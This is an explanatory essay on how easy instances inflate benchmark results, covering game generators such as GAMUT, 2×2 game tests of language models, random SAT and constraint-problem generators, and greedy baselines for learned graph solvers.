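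Fearnley and colleagues report that Lemke–Howson and support enumeration both did very poorly on covariant games. This is true for games with 300 or more actions, but at 100 actions Lemke–Howson solved all of them, including those at ρ = −0.9, where support enumeration solved none. The result of a comparison can therefore depend as much on the size of the games as on their class.

Lemke–Howson doesn't do better on all the new games either. Six of the ten settings are Blotto games, and at the largest size Lemke–Howson and support enumeration both averaged 45% on those. Support enumeration could hardly do this well unless many Blotto games had equilibria with small supports.

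Treating the table as a rerun of the 2005 tests is also a problem, because Fearnley and colleagues describe their support enumeration as brute force, going from small supports to large, and mention no pruning. It solved 56% of random games with 1,000 actions, close to the 63% that have a pure equilibrium, so at that size it was probably doing little more than checking for pure equilibria. The algorithm of Porter and colleagues solved all 20 random games of that size in its own tests, though with a 30-minute limit. The table is therefore unfair to their algorithm on random games. On Sandholm's family, pruning would have changed the result only if it removed an enormous number of supports.

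### Approximate solvers and nearly pure equilibria

Fearnley and colleagues mainly studied approximate solvers, which look for an ε-equilibrium with a small ε. They scaled all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and compared the solvers with a trivial heuristic that tries every pure profile and returns the one with the smallest ε. Few studies of equilibrium solvers include such a baseline.

On games with 2,000 actions, the best pure profile had an average ε of 0.00, to two decimals, in all eight pure classes and in random games. The average was 0.21 on covariant games at ρ = −0.9, 0.25 on Sandholm's family, and 1.00, the worst possible value, on tournament games.

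But on unit vector games it was again 0.00, even though the generator rules out pure equilibria by never placing a payoff of 1 for Player 1 on Player 2's best response. With 2,000 columns, though, one of the 1s is likely to fall on Player 2's second- or third-best action in its row, and with random payoffs that action is typically within about 0.001 of the best. Excluding exact pure equilibria therefore doesn't make a game hard for a solver that may stop at a small ε. Fearnley and colleagues conclude that their new games avoid nearly pure equilibria, but this holds only for the other four families.

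Fearnley and colleagues noticed the same problem in some famous hard games and left them out. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel had constructed these games, on which Lemke–Howson takes exponentially many steps. The games contain a few very large payoffs, so scaling to the range from 0 to 1 pushes nearly all the others close to 0. The scaled version with 30 actions per player has a pure profile from which each player can gain less than two ten-billionths by switching actions.

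The most accurate approximate solver was the Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm, which reduces ε by gradient descent over mixed strategies. It guarantees an ε of at most about 0.34, but it usually reached 0.01 or better, and its worst result across thousands of generated games was 0.14, on a Blotto game. These games were a poor guide to its worst case. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm to search for bad cases and found a game with only five actions per player on which its ε was 0.3385. Another approximate solver reached 0.024 on the same game.

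### Later tests with more players

Later papers also used GAMUT to generate games with three or more players. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* extends the mixed-integer program of Sandholm and his co-authors to more players. Its tests used 1,000 games from each of nine GAMUT classes, all with three players and three actions. The method solved every valid game, and its average time in each class was at most 0.03 seconds.

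The same paper gives earlier results for two other complete methods. The exclusion method repeatedly divides the strategy space and discards regions that cannot contain an equilibrium. It took 35,000 seconds on average on random graphical games, about two million times as long as the new method. K-uniform search tries all strategies whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, for increasing k. At k = 1 these are the pure profiles, so the search starts with the pure check. It took 0.05 seconds on random graphical games, only three times as long as the new method.

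The k-uniform search shows which classes were easy. In seven of the nine, it solved every game, in an average of 0.05 seconds or less. It had trouble only with polymatrix games, where it failed on 7%, and with covariant games, where it averaged 80 seconds and failed on 16%. The covariant games had ρ = −0.5, the lowest value possible with three players. The new method solved them in 0.03 seconds, which is much better evidence of progress than the factor of two million.

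In that paper, the solver failed on some random games that were trivial for the pure check. With five players and three actions each, it ran out of time on 58 of 100 games after 15 minutes. About 64% of such games have a pure equilibrium, which a program can find by checking the 243 action profiles. Unless this sample was unusual, at least a fifth of the games had a pure equilibrium that the solver failed to find.

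In *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared a new approximate solver with two older learning rules and, for two-player games, the Tsaknakis–Spirakis algorithm. They measured average ε on 100 games from each GAMUT class. In the tests with more than two players, each game had three to five players with three to five actions each. The new solver was best on nine classes, and Wang and colleagues highlight three of them: the multiplayer Prisoner's Dilemma, majority voting and congestion games. All three always have a pure equilibrium, so a program that checks at most 3,125 pure profiles would reach ε = 0 on every instance. Wang and colleagues cite the study by Fearnley and colleagues but did not adopt its pure baseline.

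Easy games can also affect the advice that researchers give. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* found that approximate solvers did better on GAMUT games than on random ones. It called this surprising and attributed it to the solvers' design, which guarantees worst-case but not average performance. Pure equilibria seem a simpler explanation, and the survey mentions them when it discusses learning rules. It recommends these rules for structured games such as GAMUT's. That is reasonable for games with a pure equilibrium, but checking for one directly is faster and exact. The survey lists a two-player benchmark that "better distinguishes different algorithms" among its open problems.

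Fischer and Gupte (2023), in *Multilinear formulations for computing a Nash equilibrium of multi-player games*, tried to avoid easy games by using only random games and covariant games with negative ρ. They explain that many GAMUT classes are easy even with many players, which leaves little variety among the hard ones. They ask for new generators of hard instances. Newer libraries such as *GUARD* (2025), which builds security games from real locations, offer some alternatives to GAMUT.

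Random games only partly solved the problem. In one setting, Fischer and Gupte generated ten random games with five players and ten actions per player. Simplicial subdivision and a version of Govindan–Wilson solved none of them in 15 minutes, while the new method solved all ten in 209 seconds on average. But about six of the ten should have had a pure equilibrium among their 100,000 action profiles. For those games, the new method should be compared with a search through the profiles for a pure equilibrium, which takes seconds.

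Černý and colleagues ran such a search, which took at most two seconds per game, before choosing their test games. Only random graphical games proved consistently nontrivial, so they used only this class in their main experiment.

This screening was a clear improvement on earlier practice, but it doesn't prove that the other four classes are trivial. The search always returns the pure profile with the smallest ε, but that ε may be well above zero, so a search that finishes in two seconds may not have found an equilibrium. The paper also doesn't give the ρ of its covariant games, which other researchers found hard when ρ was strongly negative.

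The main experiment used 96 random graphical games on three types of graph, chosen to be nontrivial, with a limit of one hour per game. Two earlier complete methods solved 19 and 20 of them. The new complete method solved all 96, as did ADIDAS, an approximate solver that is not guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium.

Some of the 96 games may still have been easy. One of the three graph types was the complete graph, whose games may be ordinary random games. If they are, and if the 96 games were split evenly among the types, the pure search would solve about 20 of the 32 complete-graph games on average, roughly as many as either earlier method solved in the whole experiment. The comparison did not include the pure search. Running it on the same 96 games would take a few minutes and show how many of the earlier methods' failures were on trivial instances.

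## Small matrix games as tests for language models

Researchers usually test language models on games with two or three actions per player and write the payoffs into the prompt, whereas developers test equilibrium solvers on games with hundreds of actions per player. Early results for language models were poor. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports that models such as GPT-4 did not consistently choose the best action even in 2×2 games.

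In games this small, a shortcut simpler than the pure check often works. If one player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does, then that action and the other player's best response to it form a pure equilibrium.

### What a random small game contains

In a 2×2 game with independent random payoffs, each row is equally likely to be Player 1's best response to Player 2's first action, and the same holds independently for Player 2's second action. Half the time, the same row is the best response to both actions and is therefore dominant. The same goes for Player 2, so at least one player has a dominant action in 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 of games.

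In the remaining quarter of games, each player's best action depends on the other's. Each player wants either to match the other (first action with first, second with second) or to mismatch. If both want to match or both want to mismatch, the game has two pure equilibria, as Chicken does. If one wants to match and the other to mismatch, the game has only a mixed equilibrium, as Matching Pennies does. The two cases are equally likely, so each makes up 1/8 of all games.

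*TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on every 2×2 game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. There are 4! × 4! = 576 pairs of rankings, but swapping the rows, the columns or both gives three more versions of the same game, which leaves 144 distinct games. Of these, 108 have one pure equilibrium, 18 have two and 18 have none. These shares match the ones above because a random game is equally likely to be any of the 144. In all 108 games with one pure equilibrium, at least one player has a dominant action. Including every distinct game therefore doesn't balance the benchmark, because three-quarters of them can be solved by dominance.

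One more action per player changes this a great deal. In a 3×3 game, a given action is the best response to all three of the opponent's actions with probability 1/27, so a player has a dominant action with probability 3/27 = 1/9. The chance that at least one player has one is 1 − (8/9)² = 17/81, or about 21%. The chance of a pure equilibrium falls much more slowly:

| Actions per player | Some player has a dominant action | Pure equilibrium but no dominant action | Only mixed equilibria |
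|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 3% | 71% | 26% |
| 10 | below 0.000001% | 67% | 33% |

Repeatedly removing dominated actions can also solve some games in the third column, so the second column understates how many 3×3 games dominance can solve. Even so, moving from 2×2 to 3×3 games changes the kind of reasoning a test requires as well as the amount.

### Results for each kind of game

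Wang and colleagues asked models to list all the pure equilibria of each game, or to return an empty list if there were none. An answer counted only if the whole list was right. These are the accuracies when the models reasoned step by step, with the last column giving the three groups equal weight:

| Model | One pure equilibrium (108 games) | Two (18 games) | None (18 games) | All 144 games | Equal weights |
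|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 35% | 80% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 18% | 86% | 80% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 25% | 8% | 54% | 33% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less than a point apart overall, but they failed on different games. GPT-4o often named equilibria in games that had none. Claude usually got the games with two equilibria wrong, and the size of its errors suggests that it tended to list only one of them. With equal weights, Claude moves four points ahead.

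A short program could look for a dominant action and return an empty list whenever neither player has one. It would be right on the 108 games with a dominant action and the 18 without a pure equilibrium, scoring 87.5%, higher than any of the three models. The 108 games still test strategic reasoning, since dominance is part of it, but a model could score 80% while understanding very little beyond dominance.

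Newer reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93%, and Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoning model scored about 98% or more, so single 2×2 games no longer separate strong models. *GENSTRAT* (2026) reports the same problem with the easiest of its generated multi-turn games. Wang and colleagues also combined three, five or ten games into one item that counts as correct only if every answer is right. Fewer of these items can be solved by dominance alone. If the games are random draws, it solves 42% of items with three games and 6% of items with ten. Combining games also lowers scores even though the individual games are no harder, because a model with a 93% chance on each game would get ten in a row right only 48% of the time.

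In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) generated 48 games with random payoffs but fixed the number of each type: 24 had a dominant action, 12 had two pure equilibria and 12 had only a mixed one. Two copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds, and the researchers measured how far the copies' action frequencies were from the nearest equilibrium. Play came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B.

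No model came that close in any of the 12 mixed-only games. The threshold is strict for these games because chance alone moves the frequencies. Two players who randomised perfectly between two equally likely actions would finish within 0.1 only about 37% of the time. Still, such players would miss in all 12 games well under 1% of the time, so the threshold is not the main reason for the failures. Leaving out the mixed-only games raises Qwen2.5-72B's score from 42% to 56%. A sample with the natural shares would have had half as many mixed-only games.

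### Recognising a famous game

A language model may have learned from textbooks that both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and that each player in Matching Pennies should randomise evenly. It can then give the answers to these famous games from recall, a shortcut unavailable to an equilibrium solver, which uses only the payoffs.

The results of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos on Matching Pennies are at least consistent with this. When asked for an action without reasoning, their three larger models played the two actions almost equally often, although they never came close to the correct mixture in the random mixed-only games. However, the Matching Pennies prompt stated the 50:50 solution, so the prompt may explain the result instead of memorization. An even split is also easier to produce than most mixtures. The models often produced it by alternating between the two actions, which an opponent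 could exploit.

Familiarity can also lead a model away from the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same three models cooperated in every round when asked directly for an action, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation. A test of equilibrium computation that used the original labels would therefore mostly have measured how the models reacted to those words.

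Other changes in wording also affect results. When Wang and colleagues put the payoffs of their games into short stories about businesses, lawsuits and the like, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on games without a pure equilibrium fell from 86% to less than a quarter of that. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, described each of seven economic tasks, including 2×2 games with random payoffs, in many ways without changing the incentives. They fitted a rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, then tested it on a new description. It often predicted worse than a rule fitted to the new description directly. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on average, though not in every case.

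In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) mix 4 classic games with 11 randomly generated ones. They argue that the classic games cannot leak information from training because each is a class of games, not a specific instance. This is not convincing, since a model can recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from the order of the payoffs. Their example also uses the same payoffs as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos: 3, 0, 5 and 1. A better defence is that the *CHBench* prompts number the actions and do not name the game, which removes the words that mattered most in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study.

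### What counts as a good score

Familiar games are a weakness in a test of equilibrium computation, but they can be useful for studying behavior. A researcher who wants to know how a model acts when cooperation conflicts with self-interest has good reason to choose the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its incentives are well understood and there are decades of human results for comparison.

The two purposes can even reverse the score. When both players always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the measure of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gives the largest possible distance from equilibrium. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, give the same play a perfect score. They tell each model that its counterpart is a copy of itself, let the two play once without communicating, and compare their joint payoff a with a benchmark N, the joint payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium.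 If O is the best joint payoff in the table, a result at or above the benchmark scores

(a − N) / (O − N).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the players' combined payoff is N = 2 if both defect and O = 6 if both cooperate. Two players who compute and play the equilibrium score 0, and two who cooperate score 1. The scale goes down to −1 for results below the equilibrium total.

Sinishaw and colleagues score models on seven types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and coordination games. Matching Pennies, a generalised Rock, Paper, Scissors and games with a dominant action are unscored controls. In the two zero-sum controls, every outcome has the same joint payoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven scored types. Several smaller models did well on coordination games but scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, where both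 players gain only if they choose different actions.

The researchers suggest that the models use the knowledge that the other player reasons as they do. A simpler explanation, that the models tend to choose the first action listed, would also fit much of this pattern. In a coordination game with k equally good matches, choosing at random is the worst symmetric equilibrium and produces a match 1/k of the time. If both copies always choose the first action listed, they match every time and score 1, though the same rule fails completely in anti-coordination games. The researchers rotate the action labels to control for such habits, but rotation removes this advantage only if the two copies see the actions in different orders. Running the same games without telling the models who they are playing would help separate the two explanations.

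Larger games were not consistently harder here. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.89 on 2×2 games and 0.97 on 10×10 games, and most other models showed no clear decline either. The generator keeps the type of game, such as coordination, fixed as it adds actions. In games with independent random payoffs, by contrast, adding a few actions almost eliminates dominance.

Liu and colleagues measure how many steps ahead a player seems to think. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to that, and so on up to level 3. Dominant actions are a serious problem for this measure because a player who has one chooses it at levels 1, 2 and 3, so the game can only distinguish level 0 from the rest. Each player has a dominant action in half of random 2×2 games.

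Ten of their fifteen games are 2×2, and seven of those are symmetric, meaning that the game looks the same to both players. A 2×2 symmetric game always has a pure equilibrium, because the players either have a dominant action, both want to match, or both want to mismatch. Their games may therefore be less varied than the word "random" suggests. They also fit two versions of the model. In the first, a player responds only to the level just below, and in the second, to all lower levels. Llama-3.1-70B has the highest average level of the six language models in the first version but the third highest in the second, perhaps partly because some games cannot separate the levels.

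### Separating elementary from advanced skills

Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote GAMUT, also co-wrote two tests of economic reasoning for language models. One of them, *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), divides economic rationality into 64 skills, from arithmetic to auction design, gives questions a grade level and includes a graph of which skills depend on which. For example, repeatedly removing dominated actions requires reading a payoff table, finding a best response and spotting a dominated action. Testers can then see whether a model that fails at a hard task lacks one of the easier skills. GPT-4 Turbo answered 64% of all questions correctly, but from grade 9 onwards, where questions about best responses appear, it did no better than guessing.

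The graph also exposed a problem with the test. It places finding a pure equilibrium after repeated removal of dominated actions, yet models did better at finding equilibria. Raman and colleagues concluded that their questions about pure equilibria did not adequately represent games that dominance can solve. Another possible reason is that finding a pure equilibrium does not require removing dominated actions. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model can check whether any player would gain by switching actions in each option. The evidence is also weak, because even GPT-4 Turbo was barely above guessing on the removal questions.

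A multiple-choice shortcut appears more clearly in the second test, *STEER-ME*, which covers markets where no single buyer or seller can influence the price. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) wrote its question templates with the help of a language model, and a program filled in random numbers and computed the answers. One task is to find how much labour or capital a company should use to maximise its profit, and the intended method is to take a derivative. In every correct answer that the researchers spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model had instead put each option into the profit formula and picked the one with the highest profit.

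Trying each of the four options is a trivial shortcut in a test of optimisation, and the researchers measured its effect by changing the format. GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it could see the options while reasoning and 27.1% when it saw them only afterwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. When models had to give a number of their own, none scored above 10%. A program that tried all four options would get nearly every question right, so GPT-4o's low score also reflects mistakes in carrying out the shortcut.

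In another task, which asks for the total demand of many identical consumers, the answer options revealed information about the solution. Models often failed to multiply by the number of consumers when they were not given the options, but did so when the options were included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the correct answer had six digits instead of five, probably because a very large option hinted that something had to be multiplied.

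## Random formulas and graphs, where settings decide difficulty

In GAMUT's covariant games, the sign of ρ largely determines whether a large game has a pure equilibrium. A generator's settings matter at least as much for random logical formulas, and computer scientists ran into this problem about twenty years before GAMUT.

Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that all its clauses are satisfied at once. A clause is a list of literals, at least one of which must be true, and a literal is a variable or its negation. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) restate this as ordering food for a group. Each guest is content if the order includes a dish they like or leaves out a dish they dislike, and the task is to please everyone. SAT is NP-complete, so an algorithm that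 solved every formula quickly would also give quick algorithms for thousands of other hard problems.

### Formulas that a random guess solves

In 1979, Allen Goldberg reported that a simple search procedure solved random formulas quickly on average, which was surprising for an NP-complete problem. Franco and Paull revisited the analysis in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem* (1983). The procedure was fast because the formulas were so easy that random guessing solves them too.

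The generator decides separately for each clause and each variable whether to include the variable, its negation or neither. If each choice has probability 1/3 and there are 100 variables and 500 clauses, an average clause contains about 67 literals. A random assignment makes exactly one of each variable's two literals true, and that literal is missing from a given clause with probability 2/3. The assignment violates the clause only if all 100 true literals are missing, which has probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The chance that it violates any of the 500 clauses is at most 500 times this, about 10⁻¹⁵.

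Franco (1984), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, gives the range of settings for which this works. Let p be the probability that a clause contains a given literal. (Franco's text defines p as twice this, but the limits are correct only for a single literal.) With n clauses and r variables, repeated guessing almost always succeeds in large formulas if p is above ln(n)/r. If p is below ln(n)/(2r), the formula almost always contains an empty clause, and finding one proves that the formula can't be satisfied. In the example, the limits are 6.2% and 3.1%, and the setting of 33% is far above both. The two shortcuts cover all settings except the narrow band between the limits.

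Later researchers kept the generator but chose its settings more carefully. *Randomly generated instances*, a page in the University of British Columbia's library of test formulas, lists 50 formulas of this type with 100 variables and 800 or 900 clauses. Sixteen are satisfiable, so the settings don't determine the answer, though always answering "unsatisfiable" would still be right on the other 34.

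### Clauses of fixed length

Random 3-SAT, the model that replaced Goldberg's, has exactly three different variables in every clause, each negated with probability 1/2, so empty clauses cannot occur. A random assignment satisfies a clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 500 clauses with probability (7/8)⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²⁹. Franco concluded that neither guessing nor looking for empty clauses works on large formulas of this kind at any fixed density (the number of clauses per variable).

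Other quick rules still work when the density is low. One repeatedly sets a random literal to true, unless some clause has only one literal left, in which case it sets that literal to true. It never reverses a choice. Franco reports that below 8/3 clauses per variable, this rule's chance of success stays above some fixed positive value however large the formula is. He also observed that random formulas are hardest when about half of them are satisfiable, which in his experiments happened near four clauses per variable.

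*Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) made this pattern widely known. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006), a handbook chapter on random problems, reproduces results for formulas with 50 variables and densities from 2 to 8 clauses per variable. The median number of search steps rises to a peak near the density where half of the formulas are satisfiable, then falls. For large formulas, this density is about 4.27. At low density, formulas have so many solutions that a search soon finds one. At high density, each choice quickly leads to a contradiction, so the search can rule out whole groups of assignments early.

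A short calculation gives an upper limit for the changeover. With n variables and m clauses there are 2ⁿ assignments, each of which satisfies the formula with probability (7/8)^m, so the average number of solutions is

2ⁿ × (7/8)^m.

The chance that a formula has any solution cannot exceed this average. When m/n is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, the average goes to zero as n grows, so almost no large formula above that density is satisfiable. *BeyondBench* (2025), a generated suite for language models, gives the same expression for the average but multiplies the limit by the clause length, which would put it at 15.6.

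The true changeover is well below 5.19 because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 219,000 solutions, yet roughly half the formulas have none. Gomes and Walsh warn users of random 3-SAT about this skew.

Density is an imperfect guide to the difficulty of a single formula. Random 2-SAT, with two literals per clause, also switches from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, at one clause per variable, but fast algorithms solve every 2-SAT formula. A few 3-SAT formulas far below the changeover take a very long time to solve, usually because of a bad early choice in the search, and they don't show up in median running times. Still, the peak is clear enough that when Fravel and colleagues used an optimiser to search for slow formulas from running times alone, it ended at a density near the changeover.

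Many generators therefore produce formulas at a range of densities. RandCSPBench, which *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) uses to test a neural SAT solver, covers 21 densities from 3.0 to 5.0 and sizes from 16 to 256 variables. Only six of these densities lie between 4.0 and 4.5, so an average over all 21 mostly reflects formulas away from the difficulty peak.

Some users need formulas that certainly have a solution. An obvious method is to choose an assignment in advance and reject any clause that it violates. Gomes and Walsh report that this method favours formulas with many solutions, which are much easier for local search than ordinary satisfiable ones. It also makes the hidden assignment partly guessable from the clauses. Of the eight ways to negate the literals of a three-literal clause, the generator rejects the one in which all three disagree with the hidden assignment. Each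 literal agrees with the assignment in four of the remaining seven. At a density of 4.27 clauses per variable, a variable appears about 13 times, so giving each variable the value that satisfies most of its appearances gets about 70% of the hidden assignment right.

### Constraint problems with no solution for a trivial reason

Goldberg's settings made formulas too easy to satisfy, while random constraint satisfaction problems, which generalise SAT, had the opposite fault. In these problems, each variable takes one of d values, and a constraint between two variables forbids certain pairs of values. In map colouring, for example, the variables are countries, the values are colours, and the constraints forbid neighbours from sharing a colour.

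Gomes and Walsh describe four standard generators, which differ only in whether they fix the numbers of constraints and forbidden pairs or draw them at random. The main settings are the number of variables, the number of values d, the number of constraints, and the tightness t, which is the share of the d² value pairs that a constraint forbids. In 1997, Dimitris Achlioptas and colleagues proved that if d stays fixed and t is at least 1/d, sufficiently large problems from all four generators almost certainly have no solution, and a simple check finds the reason.

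If a constraint between x and y forbids "x is red" together with every value of y, then x cannot be red in any solution, and the value red is flawed. This requires forbidding at least d pairs, so a generator that forbids exactly td² pairs per constraint can produce flawed values only if t is at least 1/d. If every value of x is flawed, perhaps because of different neighbours, then x is a flawed variable and the problem has no solution. The probability that a given variable is flawed may be small, but with a fixed number of constraints per variable it doesn't shrink as the problem grows, so a large enough problem will almost certainly contain a flawed variable.

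For instance, with three values and a tightness of 1/3, each constraint forbids 3 of the 9 pairs. There are 84 ways to choose three pairs, and exactly one rules out red for x. At the density where the average number of solutions is one, each variable has about 5.4 constraints, so red is flawed with probability 1 − e^(−5.4/84), or about 6%. A variable is flawed when all three of its values are, which has probability 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,000. A problem with 100 variables therefore has a flawed variable about 2% of the time, and one with 100,000 variables has about 24 on average.

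To find them, a program deletes every value that some constraint leaves without a compatible partner, a standard step called arc consistency. If a variable loses all its values, the problem has no solution. These problems need no search, so they are trivial instances for any benchmark meant to test search.

The proof concerns problems whose size goes to infinity, but the experiments already published used fairly small ones. Gomes and Walsh report that Ian Gent and colleagues checked how much of that work the flaws could have affected and concluded that flaws are unlikely at the sizes used in practice. The typical settings that Gomes and Walsh list support this. Some experiments used three values per variable and a tightness of 1/9 or 2/9, both below 1/3, so flaws are impossible if the generator forbids an exact number of pairs. Others used 20 variables with ten values each. Even if every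 two of those variables share a constraint that forbids half of all pairs of values, the chance of a flawed variable is below 10⁻¹⁷. *A New General Method to Generate Random Modal Formulae* (2011) likewise notes that these generators had shown no flaws in empirical tests, and that random SAT with fixed clause length doesn't have the problem.

Researchers repaired the generators anyway, since solvers improve and benchmarks grow. Gent and colleagues proposed pairing each value of one variable with a different value of the other and never forbidding those pairs, so that every value keeps a compatible partner. This rules out flawed variables, but large problems of this kind can still be unsatisfiable in ways that a slightly stronger check, which considers three variables at a time, detects in polynomial time. *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models* (2011) attributes this to multiple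 forbidden pairs within the same constraint, which can form small contradictory structures.

Another repair, Model RB, lets the number of values grow with the number of variables, n, as nᵃ for some constant a. A variable is flawed only if all its values are flawed, so this becomes less likely as the number of values grows. *Many Hard Examples in Exact Phase Transitions* calculates that the chance of a variable being flawed falls to about e^(−n^(a/2)), which shrinks much faster than the number of variables grows. Some of the hardest graphs in later tests of learned solvers also come from Model RB.

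### Language models across the range of densities

A language model can estimate whether a formula is satisfiable just by counting its clauses and variables, without solving it. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) points out that these counts give the right answer for most random formulas outside a narrow band of ratios of clauses to variables. It finds the same for sets of ordinary English sentences that a model must check for consistency.

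Hazra and colleagues generated 3-SAT formulas with up to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, and gave them to models as menus or as lists of clauses. In the main version of the task, the model had to return a satisfying assignment or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high densities but dropped to around 10% in the hard region between them. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored higher in the hard region than those four did in the easy regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much better than the older models.

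Simple rules can reproduce part of this pattern. With 10 variables and one clause per variable (a density of 1), a random assignment satisfies the formula 26% of the time. At a density of 7, a formula has 0.09 solutions on average, so answering "no solution" is right at least 91% of the time, rising to more than 99.9% at a density of 11. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the models used such cues, for example by treating a long input as a sign that no solution exists. On satisfiable formulas, the older models' accuracy also rose with the share of assignments that work, as it would if they were guessing, while R1's accuracy did not depend on that share.

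At the density where half the formulas have no solution, always answering "no solution" would score 50%, far above the 10% that the older models scored. The older models did worse because they often proposed an assignment for formulas that had no solution.

A constant answer would do even better on the companion datasets for two easier problems. One contains 29,600 2-SAT formulas, of which 4,860 are satisfiable. The other contains 31,200 Horn formulas, a restricted type that fast algorithms also solve, of which 5,036 are satisfiable. "No solution" is right 84% of the time in both. Hazra and colleagues report near-perfect scores for R1 on these problems, which is still a good result, but the margin over a constant answer is at most 16 points if the tested samples had the same shares of satisfiable formulas. The imbalance comes from the settings, since 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at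 about one clause per variable and the densities run from 1 to 10.

The formulas of Hazra and colleagues are small enough for a program to try all 1,024 assignments. They aren't necessarily trivial for a model that has to work in text, but results on formulas this small can't show what happens with larger ones. *BeyondBench* uses similar settings, with 4 to 12 variables and densities from 2.5 to 4.5. At its smallest setting, a random assignment satisfies 26% of formulas with three-literal clauses.

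In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables, generating 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Many models scored well on standard measures although they tended to call every formula satisfiable. That answer is nearly always right at density 3.5 but wrong at least 95% of the time at 5.5, so a model's average score depends heavily on which densities the tester includes.

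Zhang and colleagues also asked models how many decisions they had made while searching. A conventional solver's count peaks near 4.26, but the models' counts did not follow this pattern. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were not really searching, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a model may be bad at counting its own steps.

To fix this, they built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only if the model classified both correctly. Under this scoring, always giving the same answer scores zero and flipping a coin scores 25% on average. A rule that only counts clauses also fails, because the two formulas have almost the same number of them. Reasoning models clearly beat the others on this measure, but 3-SAT with more than 25 variables remained difficult for all of them. On 2-SAT, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model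 did very well even with more than 50 variables. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well handle larger formulas.

The same researchers translated their formulas into a graph problem and a box-packing problem. For most models, the answers to the original and translated versions agreed more than 80% of the time. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable decision rules, but it doesn't necessarily show reasoning, because a model that calls everything satisfiable would also give matching answers every time.

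A simpler safeguard is to require a satisfying assignment. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) does this in its tests of seven open reasoning models, after observing that a model can reach high accuracy by answering "satisfiable" too often. The requirement doesn't cover "unsatisfiable" answers, which have no assignment to show, so a correct one may still be a guess.

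Access to a solver removes almost all the difficulty. When Hazra and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo translate the menus into formulas and pass them to a standard solver, its accuracy reached about 100% at every density. A test that allows tools therefore measures how well the model translates, which density hardly affects.

### Greedy rules and learned solvers on graphs

Researchers have also trained neural networks to solve optimisation problems on random graphs. A popular one is the maximum independent set, the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. The trivial greedy heuristic adds the node with the fewest neighbours to the set, deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph, and repeats until no nodes are left.

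In 2022, Martin Schuetz and colleagues published a graph neural network that they said matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. In *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022) ran the greedy rule on the same kind of graphs, where either every node has three neighbours or every node has five. The greedy rule found larger sets than the network, about 6% larger with five neighbours, and was more than 10,000 times faster on graphs with a million nodes. Schuetz and colleagues had compared their network with only one older algorithm, which was much slower than the greedy rule.

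Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that these graphs were probably easy, since standard methods such as simulated annealing came within about 1% of the estimated optimum. Work in statistical physics suggests that the problem changes qualitatively only when nodes have more than 16 neighbours, so Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi proposed graphs above that limit as a harder benchmark.

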